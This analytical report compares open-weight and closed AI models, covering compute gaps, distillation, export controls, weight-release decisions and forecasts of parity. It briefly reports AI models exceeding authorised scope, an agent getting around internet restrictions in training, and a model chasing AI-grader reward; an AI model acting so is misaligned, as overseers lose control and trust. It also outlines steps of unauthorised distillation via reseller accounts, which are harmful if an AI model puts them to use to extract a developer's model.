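A follower's costs fall faster if it knows which methods are worth trying. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026), which examines whether laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute could compete with them, gives an example from biology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, knowing the outline of AlphaFold 2's architecture but not the details or the training methods. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on a standard accuracy measure, compared with about 90 for AlphaFold 2, and Ho estimates that RoseTTAFold took around half as much compute.

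OpenAI's o1 had a similar effect on language models. Several laboratories released reasoning models within months, and Ho heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. If those figures are right, the compute needed to get close to o1 fell about tenfold in a few months, far faster than the yearly rates above would predict. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, but rivals now knew that training a model to reason at length worked, and that was enough for them to know where to put their effort.

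Followers also learn from one another. When one laboratory publishes an idea, several others can use it in their next models. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on China, Luong (2026) argues that open publication lets Chinese laboratories innovate close to the frontier despite limited compute. By March 2026, other developers had built more than 100,000 models on Qwen.

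Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold gap. Leading laboratories read the same papers, and can study open-weight models more easily than followers can study closed ones. Researchers also move in both directions between leaders and followers. Followers must still work out which details matter, and Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

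Even with perfect knowledge of the method, a follower needs time to train a model. Ho uses three months as an illustrative length for a new training run, so a laboratory trying to catch up in four months would have only one month to learn the method. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release was 2.1 months, shorter than such a run, but Moonshot didn't start that model from scratch.

### Distillation, step by step

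In the strict sense, distillation means training a small model to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next word. Outsiders generally see only a closed model's text, so people now use the term for training on that text as well. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how a rival does it without permission:

1. The rival gets access to the stronger model. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so laboratories there buy access from resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 at once.
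2. It chooses a capability, such as data analysis, and sends tens of thousands of varied prompts that exercise it.
3. It saves the answers. Some prompts ask the model to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, because that reasoning is more useful for training than the answer alone.
4. It trains its own model on the prompts and answers. It can also have the stronger model grade its own model's attempts, or invent tasks for it to practise on.

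Distillation can require little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models using about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The table shows how much of R1's ability the smaller models retained. Model size here means active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (easier maths) | GPQA (science) |
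|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but lost more than half of it on AIME. On GPQA it scored less than nine points above guessing. A small model can learn how to work through familiar problems, but it has less room for knowledge. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for these scores severalfold on GPQA and at least a hundredfold on MATH. A saving measured on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a similar saving in general ability.

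Closed laboratories also distil their own models, and their results show what a well-run process can achieve with full access to the larger model. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time. On the ECI, however, GPT-5 mini is 4.4 points behind, or nearly four months of progress at the recent pace.

Some abilities transfer poorly regardless of model size. Models usually learn long tasks with software tools by trial and error in simulated environments, and a follower has to pay for that training itself. A follower also can't collect answers that the stronger model refuses to give. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers this as an explanation for K3's weakness at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so few useful examples would reach a rival. This explanation fits the scores but is unproven,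 since Moonshot may simply have trained K3 less on hacking.

### The allegations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had traced the accounts through IP addresses, payment methods and other records, in some cases to named researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

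Anthropic competes with all three companies. It also supports limits on chip exports to China, and its post presents distillation as a reason for them. Outsiders can't check the records behind its claims. OpenAI, another competitor, had made similar claims about DeepSeek in a memo to a congressional committee earlier that month. *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's claims. *Why China’s Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley* reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not answer its reporters' emails.

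The accusations grew over the following months. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to a report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai alongside the original three, and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies also challenged DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million for leaving out the cost of distilled data. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot as well, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). The American government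 has its own interest in the matter, but the agencies' advisory makes the claims harder to dismiss as one company's complaint.

Anthropic's counts give a rough idea of how much data each laboratory could have collected. The last column assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure that Ho took from Lambert.

| Laboratory | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
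| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | More than 151 million | 1.5 trillion |

DeepSeek's total exchanges with Claude come to less than half the number of examples it used to distil R1 into small models, so Claude's outputs alone can't explain much of its progress. It may have collected more from other companies' models. MiniMax had almost four times as many exchanges as Moonshot, but Moonshot has repeatedly held the open-weight lead and MiniMax has not, so access to a stronger model's outputs evidently can't replace the rest of a lab's work.

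### How many months distillation saves

No published study measures how many months distillation saves. The three American agencies describe ["significantly shorter AI development timelines"](S10) but give no figure in their summary, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify how much Chinese AI owes to distillation.

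Ho thinks distillation probably narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. His clearest example is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of their training tokens. Distillation was only part of Olmo 3's training method, so distillation itself saved at most a factor of six there. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of d, the lag becomes roughly ln(r / d) / ln a. At the slow pre-training rate of threefold a year, a threefold saving shortens the lag from 27 months to 15, and a sixfold saving shortens it to 7.

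That last figure is close to the measured lag, so ordinary progress in pre-training plus very effective distillation could explain most of the catch-up. MIRI's faster rates could also explain it without adding distillation separately, because they already include models trained on other models' outputs. Separating the effect of distillation from other progress would require comparing models that differ only in whether their developers used a stronger model's answers, and laboratories accused of distillation have little reason to publish such a comparison.

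## What could keep the closed frontier ahead

Every model to lead the ECI since 2023 has come from an American developer. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag between open-weight and closed models has many of the same causes as the gap between Chinese and American models. People who expect the lag to last or grow give five reasons: the leading developers have more money and chips, learn from paying customers, use their own AI systems for research, can obstruct distillation, and can keep their best models private.

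### Money and chips

According to Anson Ho of Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Having less compute slows followers well before the final training run, because laboratories use most of their compute on experiments, and some ideas work only at large scale. The leaders also pay researchers more. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Ho estimates that they earn about twice as much after adjusting for purchasing power.

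In the lag formula, the lag depends on the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's, so it stays the same if both triple. If the ratio doubles from 10 to 20, the lag grows by about three months at MIRI's median rate of progress. Ho thinks the ratio has changed little so far but sees reasons for it to rise. American companies are building data centres that will each cost tens of billions of dollars and hold millions of chips, while export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry constrain Chinese laboratories.

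The US export controls date from October 2022. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, explains that they restricted sales of both the most powerful chips for training language models and the equipment for making those chips. The first restriction makes it harder for Chinese laboratories to buy hardware now, and the second slows the Chinese manufacturers that might replace it. Chinese laboratories can still smuggle chips or rent them through cloud services, and Ho thinks Chinese manufacturers are more likely to catch up over time. Export controls are therefore a better reason to expect a lag over the next few years than a permanent one.

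The chip controls also don't explain why American open-weight models lag. Amazon can buy the chips that the controls deny to Moonshot, yet its Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier in December, almost twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 within six months on about an eleventh of the compute, so only a much larger compute disadvantage would add many months to the lag.

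Models also score higher when they use more compute to answer. On version 5 of its index, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, which cost about a tenth as much per task. At the lowest setting, it would have been well behind K3.1 Pro, which scored 46. But spending doesn't explain the whole lead, since GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at about an eighth of Opus 5.5's cost.

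### Customers and their data

Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Its customers provide real tasks, failures and corrections to learn from, as well as money for the next model. Lambert thinks closed laboratories have to keep moving into new areas to keep such customers, because they would switch to a far cheaper open-weight model if the difference in quality became small.

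Open-weight models now have many users too. Fireworks, a company that hosts them, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, which Cloutier and colleagues say is twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. But much of the data from this use probably never reaches the models' developers, because publishing the weights lets other companies serve the customers and see their requests. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a page comparing open-weight models, listed 19 companies serving K3.1 Pro and 27 serving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

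The strongest evidence against the data argument comes from office work. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes AA-Briefcase, a test with fully private tasks in which models work on realistic projects, producing spreadsheets, presentations and other documents from thousands of input files. Kimi K3 scored 1543 Elo points, behind only Claude Fable 5 at 1574, and passed 51 per cent of the grading criteria to Fable 5's 56 per cent. Its predecessor, K2.6, had scored 816. Moonshot made that jump despite its smaller customer base, although K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8. By October, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the test with 1812 points.

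### AI systems that speed up research

A laboratory with the strongest model can use it to build the next one. In April 2026, Ho thought the gains from this were perhaps noticeable but far from decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. It may already be changing. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and a model can lead a piece of work without making the laboratory much faster.

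Even a modest difference in speed would widen the lag over time. If closed laboratories began to progress 25 per cent faster than before while followers continued at the old pace, the closed laboratories would need only 9.6 months to make the progress that followers make in a year, so the lag would grow by 2.4 months a year. If followers also sped up, by 15 per cent, the lag would grow by only about one month a year.

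Followers would probably speed up, because they can pay for closed models or run open-weight ones that are a few months older. The leaders' remaining advantage is running more copies of better models, which again depends on chips. A stronger model is also not necessarily a better researcher. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the newsletter writer thezvi found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted and tends to pursue whatever an AI grader will reward.

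### Obstructing distillation

Closed labs already try to keep rivals from training on their models' outputs by hiding the models' reasoning and tracing suspicious accounts. Google has complained that someone prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times to extract how it reasons, according to Fast Company Middle East. Three American agencies published a joint advisory in September, but it doesn't compel anyone to act.

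If distillation cuts a follower's compute needs threefold, losing it would add nearly five months to the lag at MIRI's median rate. Added to Epoch AI's figure of four months, that would make the lag about nine months, which is what Tom's Hardware guessed would follow a successful American crackdown. The estimate depends on the threefold saving, which nobody has measured.

A crackdown may not succeed, because the reseller networks are large and distillation needs little data. Followers can also distil from one another's published models, which no closed laboratory can prevent. Blocking accounts would not stop followers from buying simulated training environments, and Lambert thinks people who focus on distillation overlook how important these environments are.

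### Models that the public cannot use

Labs can most reliably stop rivals from distilling a model by not selling them access to it. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected users. Epoch AI compared only released models in its May estimate of the lag, so it treated GPT-5.5 Pro, not Mythos Preview, as the best closed model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI limited a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS.

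When a developer holds back a finished model, the public lag, counted from the model's release, is shorter than the true lag, counted from when the developer had it. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Anthropic released Fable 5. On that assumption, any open-weight model that matches Fable 5 is nearly four months further behind Anthropic than its public lag.

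If closed labs start holding models back longer before release, the public lag can shrink even though followers are no closer to the labs' best models. The table shows a hypothetical case in which the holding time grows from two months to five.

| | Holding time | True lag | Public lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| After, if followers progress independently | 5 months | 8 months | 3 months |
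| After, if followers learn only from released models | 5 months | 11 months | 6 months |

In the second row, observers would report that open-weight models had halved their lag. In the third, they would see no change in the lag, while the laboratories with private models moved three months further ahead. Reality is probably between the two. Falling training costs help followers whether or not the leader releases anything. But distillation requires access to the leader's model, and followers learn less about which methods work from a model they cannot try. Rivals can see what is possible from restricted releases such as Mythos Preview, but they don't get outputs to train on.

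It is unclear whether holding times are growing. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for almost twice as long as the time assumed for Mythos, and Cloutier and colleagues cite these cases to argue that long delays for safety testing are nothing new. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have had a small effect on the public frontier, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. If the newer model is at least as capable, the public got that level of capability less than two months later than planned.

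### Why the lag might shrink

The first argument for a shrinking lag is saturation. If closed models get nearly everything right on a kind of task, open-weight models can catch up by continuing to improve. Lambert thinks this could happen with coding agents, and that closed laboratories would depend more on customer relationships and better products than on better models. The lag would effectively be over for a company that needs only that kind of work.

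Benchmark saturation is weaker evidence, because index maintainers remove the questions that every strong model answers. Artificial Analysis cut the physics test CritPt from 70 questions to 40 hard ones by dropping the 30 that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra scored 72 per cent on the hard questions and K3.1 Pro scored 45. If both models could solve all 30 dropped questions, this 27-point gap would have been about 15 points on the full set. The 27-point gap better reflects the difference on hard problems, but it overstates the difference for a user whose problems are mostly easy.

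Methods may also spread faster than before, because the leaders release models more often and followers see sooner what is possible. K3's result on AA-Briefcase fits this explanation, because K3 came close to the leader on a kind of work that benchmarks had not previously tested and on tasks that Moonshot could not have seen.

New developers are also releasing open-weight models. The Artificial Analysis comparison from late November includes 12 open-weight developers, among them the American companies Nvidia, Reflection and Thinking Machines. But the lag depends only on the best open-weight model, and most newcomers are far behind it. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 46, Tencent's Hy4 scored 35, and the other ten developers' best models scored between 14 and 33. Having more developers makes it less likely that open-weight releases would stop if one company quit publishing. For now, though, the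 gap to Fable 5.2, which scored 65, would grow from 19 points to 30 without K3.1 Pro.

### If the leaders pause

Closed laboratories slowed some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and a hold until 28 August on its largest planned reinforcement learning run. In late September, Press Trust of India reported a broader pause at OpenAI that covered other training of its most capable models, after an agent got around internet restrictions during a training run. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for industry-wide coordination in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier should be paced, according to the news agency ANI.

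If closed labs pause training and open-weight developers do not, the lag shrinks by at most the length of the pause, and only if every leading closed lab takes part. A two-week pause at one company would have no noticeable effect. To close a six-month lag, all the leading labs would have to pause for about six months, and open-weight developers would have to keep improving without new closed models to learn from. Delaying a release immediately shortens the lag behind publicly available closed models, but not the lag behind the best models the labs have internally.

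The pauses had no visible effect on the public frontier that autumn. The best score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 58 on 27 October to 65 in mid-November, when Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights about six weeks after OpenAI's September pause. A longer pause would help followers more, which gives the leaders a reason to seek agreements that include Chinese laboratories.

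### The forecast of parity on 3 December 2026

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), written about six months before that date, fits a straight line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and extends it to zero. Dborin, a founder of Doubleword, wasn't convinced by the result and repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis had run. The average lag across them was almost flat at just under five months. The coding lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others had risen moderately.

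On that date, Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, and K3.1 Pro had 46. At a slightly lower effort setting, Fable 5.2 tied with other closed models at 62, according to thezvi, still 16 points ahead of K3.1 Pro. On the related Progress Index, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by Raschka's count. The forecast that the lag would fall to zero was therefore about three months too low, and the forecast based on a flat average was less than two months too high.

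yaroslavvb's figures show how much such a forecast depends on the chosen points. A line from DeepSeek-V3's lag of 9.8 months to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 2.2 months, in April 2026, reaches zero in September 2026. Extending the second point to GLM-5.2's 3.4 months, just two months later, moves parity to about March 2027. If the line starts instead from DeepSeek-V3's lag on the ECI, also 3.4 months, it is flat and never reaches zero.

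Fitting a trend to the lag is hard because models come out on different days, as scaling01 also notes. On 20 April 2026, Kimi K2.6 was three points behind the best closed model on the index. Ten days later, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the gap at six points. A trend line through a few such measurements can mostly reflect who released a model last.

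The index also changed between the forecast and its target date. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the science test GPQA Diamond because models had saturated it, added AA-Briefcase and gave more weight to held-out questions. The switch to version 5 in October widened the gap from 3 points to 12, so even a correct forecast for the old index would have been wrong for the new one.

Developers who are behind gain much of their speed by copying the leaders' methods and training on the outputs of their models. These advantages shrink as the lag does, so the lag should fall more slowly as it approaches zero. Dborin's straight line doesn't include this slowdown, and extending it into 2027 would put open-weight models months ahead of every closed model. The halving pattern that Cloutier and colleagues propose at least slows in this way. It would put the next catch-up time at about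 2.4 months and never reach parity.

### What researchers forecast in 2026

In April, Ho thought the gap between Chinese and American models was unlikely to narrow much over the next two to three years, and he was less certain about what would happen after that. He also quoted Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, as suggesting that the gap might be widening. Tang's opinion counts for more than a rival's would because his company is one of those trying to catch up. The same month, Lambert described open models as in "perpetual catch-up" and expected them to struggle as the leaders moved into specialised professional work.

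Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted this with Kimi K3, which was released ten weeks later and rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks. Both can be true, because Amodei was talking only about hacking. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking, which is within his range.

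Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East in the spring that the closed laboratories' advantage was shrinking. In the summer, Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the chief technology officer of AiEnsured, went further, telling NDTV that catching up used to take ten months, now took four, and that soon there would be no gap at all. But if the lag kept falling at the same proportional rate, it would drop to 1.6 months and then to about 0.6, not to zero. Ten months is also close to yaroslavvb's doubtful figure for DeepSeek-V3. Longpre's more cautious claim fits the short lags at the end of 2026 better, but Ho's forecast runs until at least 2028, and a few good months for Moonshot are not enough to refute it.

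## Why Meta and Chinese laboratories release weights, and why some stop

The lag compares the best closed model with the best model with published weights, so it grows if the strongest followers keep their weights private, even though nobody's ability has changed. For example, Meta kept Muse Spark closed when it came out in April 2026, and no open-weight model had reached its ECI score by 28 May, when Epoch AI's data end. By best-guess scores, the lag was 6.3 months that day, but it would have been 3.7 months if Meta had published the weights.

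Some companies sell a model first and publish its weights later. If such a company holds the open-weight lead, the lag on the day of publication has two parts:

lag = time the company took to match the closed model + time it waited before publishing

By Raschka's count, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Moonshot had begun selling access to K3.1 Pro 12 days before publishing the weights, so it matched Fable 5.1 in 52 days.

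### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a political reason for publishing the Llama models, writing in 2024 that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" and would keep power from concentrating in a few companies (Fortune, 2025). The Columbia Journalism Review also reported a business reason. Google, Microsoft and Amazon can run AI models on their own cloud services and sell them cheaply, but Meta has no such service. By giving Llama away, Meta could get cloud companies to host it.

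Meta kept some control over Llama 3.2 by writing its own licence instead of using a standard open-source one. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission to use the model, which affects only Meta's largest competitors.

Meta became less open with Llama 4. It announced a very large model called Behemoth but never released the weights (RedMonk, *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, 2026). In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence posed risks and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

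Meta offered Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, in its own apps and to selected partners through a private preview. The announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), did not mention open weights. Fortune (2026) considered Muse Spark more closed than the paid models of Meta's rivals, which any customer can buy. It also reported that Meta hoped to open-source future versions.

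Four months later, Meta began publishing weights again. On 10 August, it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of Muse Spark, under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that allows commercial use. RedMonk wrote in September that Glimmer's weights were still to come, but that seems to be a mistake. *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), from Hugging Face, whose site hosts most open-weight models, describes running the model on the day it came out.

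Meta also promised to publish a version of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Zuckerberg explained the timing by saying that the new laboratories were now "up and running", according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. He promised only "some open source models".

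Meta published the weights 66 days later, on 15 October. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model that uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters for each token. Two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers can hold it in their combined memory, so it is much easier to run privately than Kimi K3. The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, but not all, use the model for free. Less than seven weeks after the release, in December, Raschka ranked Amazon's Ergo as the best American open-weight model.

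Safety, business and politics could each explain why Meta closed Muse Spark and then opened a later version. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights would be public, and reported that the model met the thresholds in its safety framework. But users can often undo such training, so it is only a weak reason to think the model was safer to publish in October than in April.

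The business explanation fits the timing better. According to TRT Haber's *Meta yeni "açık ağırlıklı" yapay zeka modeli Muse Spark Open'ı tanıttı*, Meta had announced a newer closed model a few days earlier and said it rivalled the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer the best model Meta had to sell, so Meta had less to lose by releasing its weights.

Meta also wanted the government's help. Alongside Glimmer, Zuckerberg published an essay calling on Washington to remove obstacles for American open-source developers, including disadvantages in training data. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that the return to open release gave Meta a political argument for government support and a way to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

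Zuckerberg now argues for wide access to AI, which does not always mean open weights. In a September interview covered by The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, he criticised laboratories for training more advanced models without releasing them. Meta can provide wide access with a closed model that anyone can use. If it keeps releasing each model's weights only after a better model is on sale, its open models will always trail its closed ones.

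### Alibaba

Alibaba long published its small and medium-sized Qwen models but kept its largest, the Max models, closed until Qwen 3.8-Max in the summer of 2026. RedMonk reports that Alibaba published a version with 27 billion parameters under an Apache licence and one with 2.4 trillion under a licence that restricts commercial use.

The larger model is therefore more open than earlier Max models but less open than the rest of the Qwen family. Analysts who measure the lag count a model as soon as anyone can download it, whatever its licence. A company building a product has to follow the licence, so the best model it can use may be older or weaker than the one in the estimates, in which case its lag is longer than the published figure.

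How far a licence can bind users is uncertain. Most licences rely on copyright, and RedMonk notes that the law has not settled whether copyright covers model weights. If it doesn't, a developer would have to rely on terms the user agreed to, and these may not bind someone who gets a copy from another person. Large companies with legal departments will probably comply anyway, and a developer with products to sell cares most about those customers.

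### Moonshot

Moonshot released Kimi K2 under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. RedMonk doesn't consider the modified licence open source, though Epoch AI classes the later K2.6 as unrestricted. RedMonk cites Kimi K3, which has tighter terms, as an example of developers becoming less open from one version to the next.

Moonshot also released K3 in two stages. It launched the model on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. It did nearly the same with K3.1 Pro in the autumn. The delay makes Moonshot the only seller for a short period, which for K3 was 11 of the 99 days before its successor arrived.

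Moonshot may lose less by releasing its weights than a richer company would. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) links to a report that demand for K3 was pushing Moonshot's chips to their limit and that the company was considering a stock-market listing. A company that can't serve all its customers loses little when others serve the rest. A listing could change this, because shareholders would question why competitors earn money from Moonshot's model.

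### Z.ai and DeepSeek

Z.ai has published the weights of its GLM models through 2026, including GLM-5.1, which briefly held the open-weight lead, and GLM-5.3. It can apply safeguards on its own service, but not when someone else runs the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 came out without a published safety framework, and that Z.ai did not answer questions from the news site TechCrunch. Meta, by contrast, tested Muse Spark Open against a written framework before release. Public safety commitments therefore don't seem to decide whether a Chinese laboratory publishes its weights.

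DeepSeek has the most explicit commitment to open release. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models — and the strongest US rivals* reports that DeepSeek aims to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, through open models. DeepSeek belongs to a hedge fund, High-Flyer, so it may depend less on selling access than Moonshot does. RedMonk nevertheless describes both as startups whose finances are even more uncertain than those of the closed laboratories. DeepSeek's record so far is consistent with its stated aim, since V3, R1 and V4 Pro were each its strongest model when it published them. The commitment could become harder to keep if High-Flyer can no longer fund the next training run.

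### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI has changed its practice more than once. RedMonk recounts that the company published the weights of its first GPT model in 2018 but withheld those of GPT-2 in 2019, partly because it feared people would use the model to flood the internet with spam. It released them nine months later. OpenAI kept GPT-3 and its successors closed, but published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025.

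gpt-oss-120b was not a copy of OpenAI's best model. It scored slightly below the full o1, then almost eight months old, and about nine ECI points below GPT-5, which followed two days later. OpenAI itself compared gpt-oss-120b to o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models.

A closed laboratory can publish a weaker model without hurting its main business much, because customers who need the best model still have to pay for it. Releasing gpt-oss-120b gave OpenAI something to offer customers who must run a model on their own computers and don't want a Chinese one. Understanding AI spoke to several people whose organisations could not use Qwen or other Chinese open models for branding or compliance reasons. It called gpt-oss-120b "almost certainly" the most capable American open model in December 2025, but could not tell whether OpenAI would release a successor.

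Releases like gpt-oss hardly affect the general lag. They would shorten it only if the released model were better than the best one from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. gpt-oss-120b did not shorten it, because Qwen3-235B Thinking already scored higher on the ECI.

### How long developers wait to publish

RedMonk thinks developers are waiting longer to publish a model's weights after announcing it, and that the reasons are now more often commercial than safety-related. It estimates that the wait is usually 10 to 14 days for Chinese models and often a hundred days or more for American ones.

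| Model | Announcement or launch | Weights | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 18 April 2024 | 23 July 2024 | 96 days |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 | Never published | – |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 (planned) | 11 days |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | 10 August 2026 | None |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | By 10 August 2026 | 15 October 2026 | At least 66 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | 12 days |

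The table is better evidence for the difference between the two countries than for the trend. Moonshot's wait hardly changed between July and November. The 96 days for Llama 3.1-405B seem to be counted from the launch of the smaller Llama 3 models, when Meta was still training the large one, so most of that time was not a delay in publishing a finished model. Only Muse Spark 1.2 clearly had a long wait between going on sale and becoming downloadable.

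If Moonshot began to wait 66 days before publishing weights, the measured lag for a model like K3.1 Pro would rise by almost two months. Analysts would then have to check whether the increase came from slower research or only from later publication.

### What a company gains from free weights

Some companies publish models because doing so helps them sell something else. Nvidia's Nemotron models help it sell chips, and IBM sells consulting and software to companies that use its Granite models. Alibaba and Google can use open models to draw customers to their cloud services. RedMonk considers open weights, like open-source software, a tactic rather than a business model.

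Amazon shows how this reasoning can change a company's behaviour. In 2025, the head of its cloud business, Matt Garman, told analysts, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." A year later, Amazon published Ergo. Amazon sells computing to people who run models, so it can profit from a free model in a way that a company that sells only models cannot.

Free weights also bring in users who would never send their data to the developer. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service, said that it ran its Chinese models only through approved American providers, which kept the data separate, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a November 2026 Reuters report in Hindustan Times. Alibaba earns little or nothing from such use, but more engineers learn to work with Qwen and build tools for it. A developer may also find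 it easier to hire researchers if other people use and admire its work.

By one count that RedMonk cites, Chinese open-weight models' share of business use on OpenRouter rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in the summer of 2026. OpenRouter is a marketplace that lets customers switch between models, so its users probably care more about price than most businesses do. Still, a few enthusiasts alone could not account for such a large increase.

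A free model can also push down rivals' prices. K3 launched at a price 40 per cent below that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Axios described it as a threat to the prices and valuations of American laboratories. A company that trails the leader may gain more from this than it loses in sales. The pressure is weaker than the list price suggests, because K3 uses many tokens and cost more to run than Opus 4.8 on at least one test of office work.

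Alderson argues in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that customers of closed models benefit from this competition too. Without strong open-weight models, a handful of companies could raise prices, and the cost of training would keep new competitors out. Alderson also considers the opposite outcome, in which better hardware makes it cheaper to train a good enough model. Alderson argues that distillation could not fully replace open weights, because it requires a strong base model, and those would become scarce.

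### What it loses, and why training costs matter

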